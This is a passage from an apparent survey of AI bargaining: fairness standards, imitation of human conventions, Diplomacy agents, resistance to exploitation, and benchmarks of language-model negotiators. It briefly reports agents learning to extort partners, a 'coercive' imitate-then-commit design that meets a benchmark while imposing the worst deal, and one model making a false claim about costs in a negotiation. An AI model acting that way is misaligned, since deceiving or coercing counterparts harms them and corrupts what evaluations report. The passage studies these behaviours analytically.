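For a game of T rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected altruistic regret is at most

2δ + E + [1 + 2(T − m)/T] × ε

where E is the error from imperfect imitation. With K recorded games and |Θ| possible types, E is at most

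N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ × |Θ| × m² × log K / K

The number of records needed therefore grows exponentially with m, the length of the imitation phase, rather than with the length of the whole game. This greatly reduces the data needed if members of the population agree on a deal quickly, but even with two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, the formula puts E below 0.1 only after about 36 million recorded games. The formula describes the worst case, so a population with a simple convention could require far fewer.

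The records are also hard to obtain in bargaining, because they must include what each deal was worth to each side. A list of past house sales shows the prices but not the most each buyer would have paid.

### Whose deal counts as success

The concert game has two efficient equilibria, Bach at (4, 1) and Stravinsky at (2, 2). If the agent is player 1, Bach is the worst efficient equilibrium for its partner, who gets only 1 point. The table gives altruistic regret in the game's original points.

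| What the players do | Player 2's average payoff | Player 1's altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 | −1 |
| Randomise separately, in equilibrium | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always mismatch | 0 | 1 |

An agent that imposes Bach has no altruistic regret, even if every member of the population considers Stravinsky fair. A firm could have its agent imitate the population long enough to pass the handshake and then always choose Bach. A consistent player 2 would come to accept this, and the firm could truthfully report that it had met the benchmark. Loftin and colleagues call the committed phase "coercive". Their measure does protect the partner from getting less than its worst efficient deal, which is more than agents with clashing standards achieved in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

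Minimizing altruistic regret would lead to the opposite result, with player 1's agent always conceding Stravinsky because that gives player 2 the most. Neither extreme depends on what player 2 thinks is fair. The measure also leaves out the agent's own payoff. Matching on Stravinsky in half the rounds and mismatching in the others gives player 2 an average of 1, so altruistic regret is zero even though half the surplus is lost. Imitate-then-commit avoids this loss in the concert game because a partner's best response to a fixed concert is to choose it too.

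The theory can take a fairness standard into account only if the partner would give up money to enforce it, however sincerely the partner holds it. Suppose the payoffs in player 2's type include the Fehr-Schmidt penalty for being behind. Bach is then worth 1 − 3α to player 2. If α is above 1/3, this is less than the 0 player 2 gets from a mismatch, so Bach is no longer an equilibrium. Stravinsky becomes the only efficient one, and imposing Bach would count as a complete failure. If α is 0.3, Bach is worth 0.1 to player 2 and still counts as full success under the benchmark, even though player 2 dislikes the inequality almost as much.

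### Adding a little observed play to training

Imitating people directly takes a lot of data, while self-play takes none but may find the wrong convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combine the two. Their agents train in simulation to maximise

expected reward + λ × log-probability of the moves observed in the real group

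The second term rewards policies that would have produced the observed moves, and λ sets its weight. The method assumes that the group already plays some equilibrium, so the observations are needed only to identify which one, and the agent can learn the rest through self-play.

In the concert game, a single observation could be enough. Suppose player 1 begins training by choosing a concert at random, and then player 2 and player 1 take turns switching to their best responses. Player 2 matches player 1, player 1 has no reason to change, and training ends at the concert player 1 started with, so it reaches Stravinsky half the time. If the designer has seen a real player 1 choose Stravinsky and starts training there, it reaches Stravinsky every time. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general version of this for two-player games in which one player's move toward a convention makes that convention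 more attractive to the other.

They tested the method in three simulated environments. In a traffic game, ten agents had to reach their goals without colliding, and they learned to drive on the left in some training runs and on the right in others. Twenty observed moves, two for each agent, were enough for a new agent to learn which side its group drove on, but far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone.

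In a language game, a speaker used any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so at least 6,840 incompatible languages were possible. Imitation was enough to train a speaker, because it only had to link three landmarks to three symbols. Imitation failed badly for listeners, who also had to learn how to move, but the combined method worked with relatively few observations.

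The third environment was a version of Stag Hunt, in which two players can gather plants alone for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns no points while the partner is still gathering plants. Agents trained with the new method often did learn to, given a moderate number of observations of successful hunters. Observing others can therefore lead agents to a better convention than self-play alone.

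Everyone in these tests wanted to follow the existing convention, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave partly conflicting incentives to future work. Their assumption that the group plays one equilibrium is less likely to hold in bargaining. If 60% of the people in player 2's role always choose Stravinsky and 40% always choose Bach, imitation would push the agent towards choosing Stravinsky 60% of the time, a policy that nobody in the group follows.

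A group's behavior may not reveal its fairness standard, even when everyone follows the same convention. People who alternate between the concerts could be following either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. The two can lead to different deals once a new rule limits how often the players may choose Bach, and observations from the old game can't show which deal to expect. An observer could at least keep both possibilities open by using Bayesian norm inference, described in "Type-based reasoning: inferring a partner's fairness standard from its moves".

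Observed deals also reflect bargaining power. An agent trained on the contracts from the startup experiment described earlier would learn what entrepreneurs accepted, which was less than they considered fair. If it then negotiated on behalf of investors, it would have no reason to offer more.

### Diplomacy as a large-scale test

No-press Diplomacy, a board game, is a much more complex test of learning from human play. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and cannot talk to each other. They need temporary allies to make progress. One player's unit can support another's attack only if its order exactly matches the attacker's move, so allies must anticipate each other. The players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

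Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained the agent DipNet to imitate people, using more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot, a stronger agent, also learned from human games and added a search one turn ahead. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained their agent, DORA, entirely through self-play, with no human data.

In a two-player version of the game, with no possible allies, DORA won 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. The seven-player results depended much more on who else was playing. The table shows how one agent scored in games with six copies of another. The "human-initialised" agent began with networks trained on human games and kept choosing from human-like moves while it trained against itself.

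| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-initialised | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well among DipNets, which are weak players, but scored below average among SearchBots. It was also a poor match for agents trained by the same method from a different random start. These results suggest that self-play settles on one of many incompatible ways to cooperate, and that starting from human play makes it more likely to settle on one that works with human-like partners.

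### Staying close to human play

Starting from human play doesn't stop an agent from drifting away from it as it trains. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore add a penalty for doing so. Their agent chooses its policy π to maximise

expected payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is a policy that imitates people and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

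τ(a) × e^(expected payoff of a / λ)

Suppose people in player 1's role choose Stravinsky 80% of the time, and player 2 is equally likely to choose either concert. Player 1 then expects 2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky. The agent chooses Bach 22% of the time with λ = 10, close to the human rate of 20%, but 40% of the time with λ = 1 and nearly always with λ = 0.1. In bargaining, λ would determine how much payoff an agent gives up to follow the group's custom.

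In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that the trade-off was surprisingly mild. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves more accurately than search without a penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders that people gave.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the same penalty throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. While planning, it assumes that other players have a range of values of λ, so that some stick closely to human habits and others care more about winning. It plays with a low λ itself. The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and BRBot, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. BRBot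 was trained as a best response to the imitation policy, much as fictitious co-play trains a best response to a pool. Each agent played 50 games, each against six anonymous humans. The last column ranks the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
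| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the margins of error, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is not. The results also don't show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. In a separate test with a varied pool of AI agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a margin of error of about one point. In that test, staying close to human play clearly worked better than only training a best response to it.

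Diplodocus's scores in Diplomacy don't show whether it treated its allies fairly. Players' scores always add up to 100%, so any points the agent gained came from other players, and it could have gained them by being a reliable ally or by betraying people at the right moment. Three expert players reviewed the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. This is encouraging, but they were judging how useful it would be as an ally in a game that only one player can win, not how it would divide a surplus.

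## Adapting to a partner without being exploited

Most of the methods described so far make an agent better at going along with its partner. In bargaining, a partner can take advantage of this by refusing every deal except its favourite. An agent's exploitability is how much a partner can gain at its expense by taking advantage of how it adapts.

### Why robustness makes an agent exploitable

Stastny and colleagues argue that no agent can be both fully robust to partners with other norms and impossible to exploit. Suppose the policy pair (n₁, n₂) is an equilibrium under one norm and (m₁, m₂) is an equilibrium under another. If player 1 follows the first norm and player 2 follows the second, they play n₁ and m₂.

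Because (m₁, m₂) is an equilibrium, m₁ is a best response to m₂, and player 1 can't do better by playing n₁ instead:

V₁(n₁, m₂) ≤ V₁(m₁, m₂)

In the same way, n₂ is a best response to n₁, so player 2 can't do better by playing m₂:

V₂(n₁, m₂) ≤ V₂(n₁, n₂)

Each player therefore gets at most what it would have gotten under its partner's norm. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. If player 1's norm is Bach and player 2's is Stravinsky, player 1 gets at most 2 per round and player 2 at most 1.

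The paper states a stronger bound, that neither player can get more than it would under whichever norm gives it less. This doesn't follow just from both norms being equilibria. Suppose we change the concert game so that the players get (3, 0) when player 1 chooses Stravinsky and player 2 chooses Bach. Both concerts are still equilibria, but if each player follows the norm the other prefers, player 1 gets 3, which is more than the 2 it gets when both choose Stravinsky. The two bounds agree when each player follows the norm it prefers.

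Players with a shared signal could reach the limit of (2, 1) by both going to Bach in a third of rounds, both going to Stravinsky in another third, and deliberately mismatching in the rest. Each would get more than in the equilibrium where they randomise separately, which gives (4/3, 2/3), but their combined payoff would be lower than if they always went to the same concert, whichever one it was.

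Suppose player 1 wants to do better with a partner that always chooses Stravinsky, and so chooses Stravinsky too in a fraction x of rounds. Each player then earns 2x per round. A partner that accepts Bach earns 1, so it gains 2x − 1 per round by switching to always choosing Stravinsky.

| Player 1 gives way in | Player 1 earns with a rigid partner | Partner gains by becoming rigid |
|---|---|---|
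| No rounds | 0 | −1 |
| Half of rounds | 1 | 0 |
| Three quarters of rounds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All rounds | 2 | 1 |

If player 1 yields more than half the time, agreeing on Bach is no longer an equilibrium, because its partner does better by refusing. Stastny and colleagues point out that this trade-off holds even if the agents can exchange meaningful messages.

An adaptive agent can protect itself somewhat by favouring its own norm when it redraws. Suppose player 1 draws Bach 90% of the time instead of 50%. With an adaptive partner that draws evenly, the pair still mismatches once on average but settles on Bach nine times in ten. With a partner that insists on Stravinsky, the average number of mismatches rises from one to nine. If both players favour their own concert 90% of the time, they mismatch an average of about 4.6 times and neither gains an advantage.

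### How agents learn to extort

A partner can also exploit an agent without being completely rigid. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an extortionate strategy rewards the other player for cooperating but keeps most of the gains. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) reanalyses an experiment in which people played against such a strategy. Each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned €0.50 and the other earned nothing.

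The most extortionate program never cooperated in the round after its partner defected. It cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, and 54% of the time after it had defected while its partner cooperated. At these rates, a partner who always cooperates would earn about €0.19 per round, while the program would earn €0.37. A partner who always defects would earn only €0.10, so a player who cares only about money should cooperate and accept the unequal split.

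*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* shows that agents can learn extortion without being programmed to. Its agents played 100-round games in which mutual cooperation gave each player 1, mutual defection gave 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner lost 1. In half of the training games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to infer their partner's type from the moves.

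Agents trained with this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds and with both learning algorithms tested. The agents ended up defecting if the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or kept them but told the agents whom they were playing.

To find out why, they trained the agents in stages:

1. An agent that trained only with fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and switch to a best response within a single game.
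2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. They then trained two extorters against each other. Each one's attempts to make the other cooperate moved both toward cooperation.

This explains the results of the changed training. If an agent's training partners don't vary, or if labels identify them, the agent doesn't need to learn to adapt during play. Its partner then has no adaptation to exploit through extortion, and so has less reason to do anything but defect.

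The last stage was less reliable with the more standard of the two algorithms. That algorithm's extorter averaged about 1.25 per round in the second stage, which leaves the other player at most 0.5. When two such extorters trained together, they first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

### What changes when there are several good outcomes

Agents could probably learn to extort each other in the concert game too, because an agent trained to match fixed partners gives way to anyone who insists. But mutual extortion is less likely to end well there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each extorter wants the other to cooperate more, and if both give way, they reach the one obvious cooperative outcome. In the concert game, the players mismatch if both give way or both hold out. They match only if exactly one gives way, and the pressure they put on each other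 doesn't determine which.

Training may settle this by chance. McAvoy and colleagues simulated the hero game, a symmetric relative of Bach or Stravinsky, with two learners that each pursued only their own payoff. The learners often settled on the outcome that one of them preferred. If this also happened in the concert game, agents from different training runs could clash, like the Chicken-playing agents described earlier.

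Punishment works well against exploitation in social dilemmas but may be less useful in bargaining when the fairness standard is unknown. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired a cooperative agent with a standard self-interested learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each a reward of 3. The cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the learner 3.7. When they let their agent switch temporarily to a hostile policy after its partner's moves had reduced its reward too much, the learner began to cooperate, and the pair's total reached 5.99 out of a possible 6.

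Morri and colleagues also tested the agent in a game where two players must clean a river for apples to grow. The purely cooperative agent and its partner earned a combined reward of 18, compared with 16 when the agent could punish. The margins of error overlap, but the researchers suggest that punishment helps less when coordination is the main difficulty.

Their agent can also misjudge its partner's rewards in bargaining. It can't observe them, so it estimates them as what it would earn itself if the two players swapped actions. When both choose Bach, swapping changes nothing, so player 1 estimates that player 2 also gets 4, when player 2 actually gets 1. Player 1 would therefore insist on Bach partly because it overestimates how well player 2 does there.

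### Proportional refusal

An agent that refuses every unfair deal protects itself from exploitation, but it gets nothing from partners who sincerely disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting some unfair deals, provided both sides do worse than under the deal the agent considers fair.

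His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating throughout gives (12, 12) and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). The agent considers (12, 12) fair and refuses a demand for (9, 14). Another partner may sincerely think (11, 13) is fair. The agent refuses that too, but it can accept (10, 11), which is better for both than (8, 8). The partner still gets less than the 12 it would have had under the agent's standard, so it gains nothing by claiming a biased standard.

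*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this idea as a procedure. Each player specifies which outcomes it would not regard as exploitation, and the procedure picks an outcome that is acceptable to everyone and that no other acceptable outcome improves on. The post proves that such an outcome exists whenever the players' standards meet a continuity condition.

In one of its examples, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the other to fall 0.1 points below 0.8. If both end up with u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), which gives about 0.77 each. Both get almost a quarter less than they would under full cooperation because each claimed slightly too much.

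Yudkowsky's original rule needs a suitable compromise to exist. A later version, which he presented in a work of fiction, creates one by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains this version, which we can call proportional refusal. If the fair deal gives the partner F, the offered deal gives it Y, and no deal gives it d, the agent accepts with a probability just below

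(F − d) / (Y − d)

The partner's expected payoff from the unfair offer is then just below F, so it would have done better by offering the fair deal.

Suppose two players are dividing ten units, the agent considers five each to be fair, and its partner offers it four. If the agent refuses, both players get zero. The agent accepts with probability just under 5/6. Its partner, who would keep six units, therefore expects slightly less than 5/6 × 6 = 5, and the agent expects about 5/6 × 4 = 3.3. The table compares this rule with accepting every offer and with refusing every unfair one. The last column assumes that the partner knows the agent's rule, offers whole units and maximises its own payoff.

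| Agent's rule | Agent's expected payoff from an offer of 4 | Partner's expected payoff | What the agent gets from a partner that knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Refuse any offer below 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportional refusal | about 3.3 | just under 5 | 5 |

Compared with accepting every offer, an agent using proportional refusal earns about 0.7 units less with a partner that will never offer more than four, and four units more with a partner that adjusts its offer to the agent's rule. If these were the only two kinds of partner, accepting everything would be better only if more than six sevenths of them were the rigid kind.

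The agent also needs to refuse less often when failing to reach a deal would be very bad for its partner. Samin gives the example of a game of Chicken in which the partner gets 2 from the fair outcome, 5 from getting its way and −100 from a crash. By the formula, the agent can give way with probability 102/105, or about 97% of the time. But if the partner in the ten-unit example could get two units elsewhere, the agent could accept an offer of four at most 3/4 of the time, down from 5/6, assuming that five each was still the fair split.

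In the concert game, a utilitarian player 1 would give way to a partner that insists on Stravinsky in just under half of the rounds, the limit in the earlier table. If player 1's standard were the Nash solution, which gives its partner 1.5, it could give way in just under three quarters of the rounds. An egalitarian player 2 would also give way just under half the time to a player that insists on Bach. If a utilitarian player 1 and an egalitarian player 2 both give way this often without a shared signal, they expect about (1.5, 0.75), somewhat below the limit of (2, 1).

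### Objections to proportional refusal

The rule specifies how an agent should defend a fairness standard but not which standard to have. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and assumes that some fair solution is given. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?* argues that a standard can't be derived from the numbers in a game, because either player's utilities can be rescaled without changing that player's behaviour.

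The agent also has to know enough about its partner's payoffs to calculate the probability. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about those payoffs to refuse altogether. Negotiators often know little about each other's payoffs, and then the rule may do no better than refusal.

The post about the ultimatum game also discusses whether refusing unfair offers is itself a threat. Suppose a proposer plans to keep nine dollars out of ten, and the responder announces that it will reject anything below five. The responder would lose money by following through, and makes the announcement only to change the offer. Many people who recommend refusing unfair offers also recommend never giving in to threats, which seems to entitle the proposer to ignore the announcement. One possible answer is that a demand is a threat only if it is for more than a fair share, but that again requires a standard of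 fairness.

A related objection is that the partner can commit to a policy too. Each side wants a policy that doesn't bend to the other's demands, so that the other will demand less. Samin answers that committing to an unfair demand doesn't benefit the partner if the agent uses proportional refusal. This is true if the partner knows the agent's policy in advance, but a partner that expected an opponent that would give in may have already committed.

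Repeated offers create a more practical problem. If the partner offers four units, which the agent accepts with probability 5/6, and offers five after a refusal, the partner expects to keep 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 5 ≈ 5.8 units. That is more than it would keep by offering five at once. Samin suggests turning down early offers and applying the lottery only to the partner's final one. However, a commenter notes that partners sometimes improve their offers because they have learned something new, and the agent may not be able to distinguish this from a tactic.

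The penalty for an unfair offer may also be too small for a partner to notice. If the agent accepts an offer of four with a probability only slightly below 5/6, a partner that learns by trial and error will see almost no difference between offering four and offering five. Accepting it 75% of the time would make the difference clearer by lowering the partner's expected payoff to 4.5, but it would also lower the agent's from 3.3 to 3. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues that stronger penalties are useful when agents can't fully trust what they know about each other.

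### Learners that value fairness

An agent could also resist exploitation by caring about fairness while it learns. McAvoy and colleagues compare selfish learners, which change their strategy only if this raises their own payoff, with learners that have two goals. These learners try to raise the total payoff when the players are doing about equally well, and to reduce the gap between them when they are not. The probability of pursuing the total at any step is

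e^(−(payoff gap)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality.

In a simulated repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 and gave its partner 2. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating fully, but most pairs did if just one of the two learners valued fairness. That learner had to aim for both a high total payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that only tried to raise the total was exploited by a selfish partner, and one that only tried to equalise payoffs usually ended up with equal but low payoffs.

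The hero game is closer to bargaining because the players prefer different equilibria. Pairs with at least one fairness-minded learner reliably took turns, even when the other was selfish. This is encouraging because the fairness-minded learner changed its partner's behaviour without a prior agreement.

However, McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete, so that more successful rules became more common. Given enough time to learn, fairness-minded learning could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the hero game. Selfish pairs in the hero game already earned the highest possible average payoff, though they often divided it unequally. A firm whose agents were equally likely to come out ahead or behind would therefore have little financial reason to make them fairer.

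The method also has a built-in fairness standard, equal payoffs, and σ determines how strictly the learner applies it. At Bach in the asymmetric concert game, where the payoff gap is 3, a learner with σ = 1 would try to raise the total in only about 1% of its steps, so it would behave much like an egalitarian. With σ = 10, it would do so in about 96% of its steps and behave much like a utilitarian. Two firms could therefore use the same method with different values of σ and build agents that disagree.

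People seem to resist extortion for similar reasons. In the experiment that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed, participants cooperated 31% of the time in the first three of 60 rounds, both with the extortionate program and with a generous one that accepted less than its partner. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one, although cooperating more was equally profitable with both. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer. An extortionate negotiating agent might therefore do worse with people who think it is human than with people who know it is not.

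### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach lets the agents keep their demands but makes disagreement less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they were going to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld.

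*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the same organisation, describes two main forms of safe Pareto improvement. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal, which it doesn't originally care about, and respond to threats against that goal as it would to ordinary threats, so that any threat carried out does less real damage. Agents can also use renegotiation programs. They bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree and both have such a program, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match.

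The agenda emphasises that agents can benefit without agreeing on what is fair. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain conditions, agents prefer to use a form of renegotiation that leaves each no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other. In the concert game, player 1 would get at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, even if both insisted on their favourite. These minimums equal the limits on what two unexploitable agents can earn when their norms clash.

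The guarantee could also encourage agents to demand more. Without it, player 1 gets 0 by insisting on Bach with a rigid partner and 2 by giving way. With it, player 1 gets at least 2 by insisting, and 4 if the partner gives in, so player 1 no longer has a reason to concede. The same is true of player 2. Two players who would otherwise have taken turns, for payoffs of (3, 1.5), might now both insist and get only (2, 1).

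The agenda recognises this risk and expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage their partners to raise their demands. How to state that condition precisely is still open. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Finding a suitable improvement can be difficult too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three settings and gives efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists in some cases, but shows that the problem is NP-hard in others, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

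## Language models as bargainers

A language model can negotiate with a partner it has never trained with, and its training text contains many arguments about what is fair. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models usually reached deals easily. It is much less clear whether they can detect and accommodate a partner's fairness standard, because researchers have rarely given the two sides different standards.

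### Working toward a shared goal

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured how well models work together when they have no conflict of interest. They gave two agents copies of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half of its cells hidden. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. If the shortest route had *a* steps and the agents stopped *b* steps from the goal, they scored (*a* − *b*)/*a*.

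Half of the 32 models scored almost perfectly when they worked alone and saw the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when they worked alone but had to combine two partial maps. Nearly all of them did worse working with a copy of themselves than alone.

| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
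| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies working together almost never did. GPT-5 did about as well in pairs as alone, even on 10 × 10 mazes, so this test is probably too easy for today's stronger models.

Some pairs failed because they used different conventions. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, which hid the misunderstanding.

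A clear opening message helped a great deal. Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one game that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style instead of describing the whole map. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message, then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. This improved the result substantially, while bringing o3 in later helped less.

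Models did not always work best with a copy of themselves, although agents in Hanabi usually do. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 with itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first. Two copies of Claude sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move. They also sometimes explored the maze separately, which the automatic grading could not handle, so the 0.48 is probably too low.

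Both agents in the maze gain when one adopts the other's coordinates, but in a negotiation, the agent that sets the terms of the conversation may also get the better deal.

### Stating a fairness standard

An agent bargaining with a stranger has to state a fairness standard and act on it, infer its partner's standard, and conform to that standard when necessary without being exploited. A single score can conflate these three abilities.

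Language models' offers often differ from people's, even though the models can easily generate text about fairness. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models. Only one made ultimatum game offers that matched the human average of 40% of the total. None matched human giving in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

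A claim about fairness can also be a bargaining tactic. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation between two GPT-5.1 agents in which one challenges the other's claim that a trade is fair. In another, between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, one side makes a false claim about costs. These are only illustrations, but they show why an agent shouldn't assume that its partner's stated standard is sincere.

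Models' behaviour may be better evidence of their fairness standards than their statements. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agent achieved 74–80% across all versions.

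People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one-for-one chip trades. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agent asked for more chips than it offered, and its partners often refused.

A one-for-one chip trade can look fair and still split the gains unevenly. Suppose green chips are worth $0.50 to both players, while red chips are worth $0.90 to the proposer and $0.40 to the partner. If the proposer trades a green chip for a red one, the proposer gains $0.40 and the partner gains $0.10. People may have used this rule because everyone could see the number of chips but not what they were worth.

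Each group in the experiment contained only people, only language models or only Bayesian agents. The results therefore show how each kind of agent behaves with others like it, but not whether GPT-4o would recognise the one-for-one rule or how much it would concede to the Bayesian agent.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, tested newer models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate a price together with other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. The same model played both sides. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models.

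Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But the deals left 33–43% of the possible joint gain unclaimed, mostly because the agents missed useful trades between terms. For example, a tenant who doesn't mind a long lease could accept one in return for a lower rent.

At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even. A deal counts as efficient if it comes within about 5% of the largest joint gain, and as reasonably even if the two sides' shares of that maximum have a product of at least 0.20. This is a fairly loose requirement, since it allows any split between roughly 28:72 and 72:28 when no gain is wasted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an efficient deal 21.2% of the time, but only 8.5% of its deals were both efficient and reasonably even. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%.

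AgenticPay's main score has a built-in fairness standard. The quality of a deal is four times the product of the two shares, so it peaks when the sides split the largest possible gain equally. If both sides believed the buyer deserved 80%, an efficient deal on those terms would still get only 0.64 out of 1 for quality. The score measures how close a deal comes to the designers' standard, not whether the agents understood each other's standards.

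### Inferring what the partner wants

Telling a language model its partner's preferences can make it concede more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each side had private weights for them. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

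The informed agents identified their partner's priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller used the information to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. When both sides had the list, their combined utility rose only slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 on a scale where each side's ideal contract is worth 1.

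The final deals depended more on the first price mentioned than on the agents' actual priorities. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to name something to give up and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Aharon and colleagues found a similar result in silent coordination on the Bargaining Table, where a larger model's better choices mostly benefited its partner.

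Explicit reasoning about the partner did help in AgenticPay, where agents wrote a private estimate of the other side's limit and tactics before each message. When Liu, Gu and colleagues removed this step from the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Cosentino and colleagues, who asked whether the informed side did better for itself, because AgenticPay gives higher scores to deals that are good for both sides.

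Both experiments test whether models can infer preferences, but not whether they can infer a fairness standard. A seller who learns that a buyer cares most about price still doesn't know what price the buyer would consider fair.

### Conforming to an unfamiliar partner

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Concordia contest, which tested whether agents could fit in with a group they had not met. Twenty-five teams built agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over fruit, negotiated an alliance between villages, organised a strike, played social dilemmas and chose a pub with friends who had different favourites. The final tests used new scenarios and partners.

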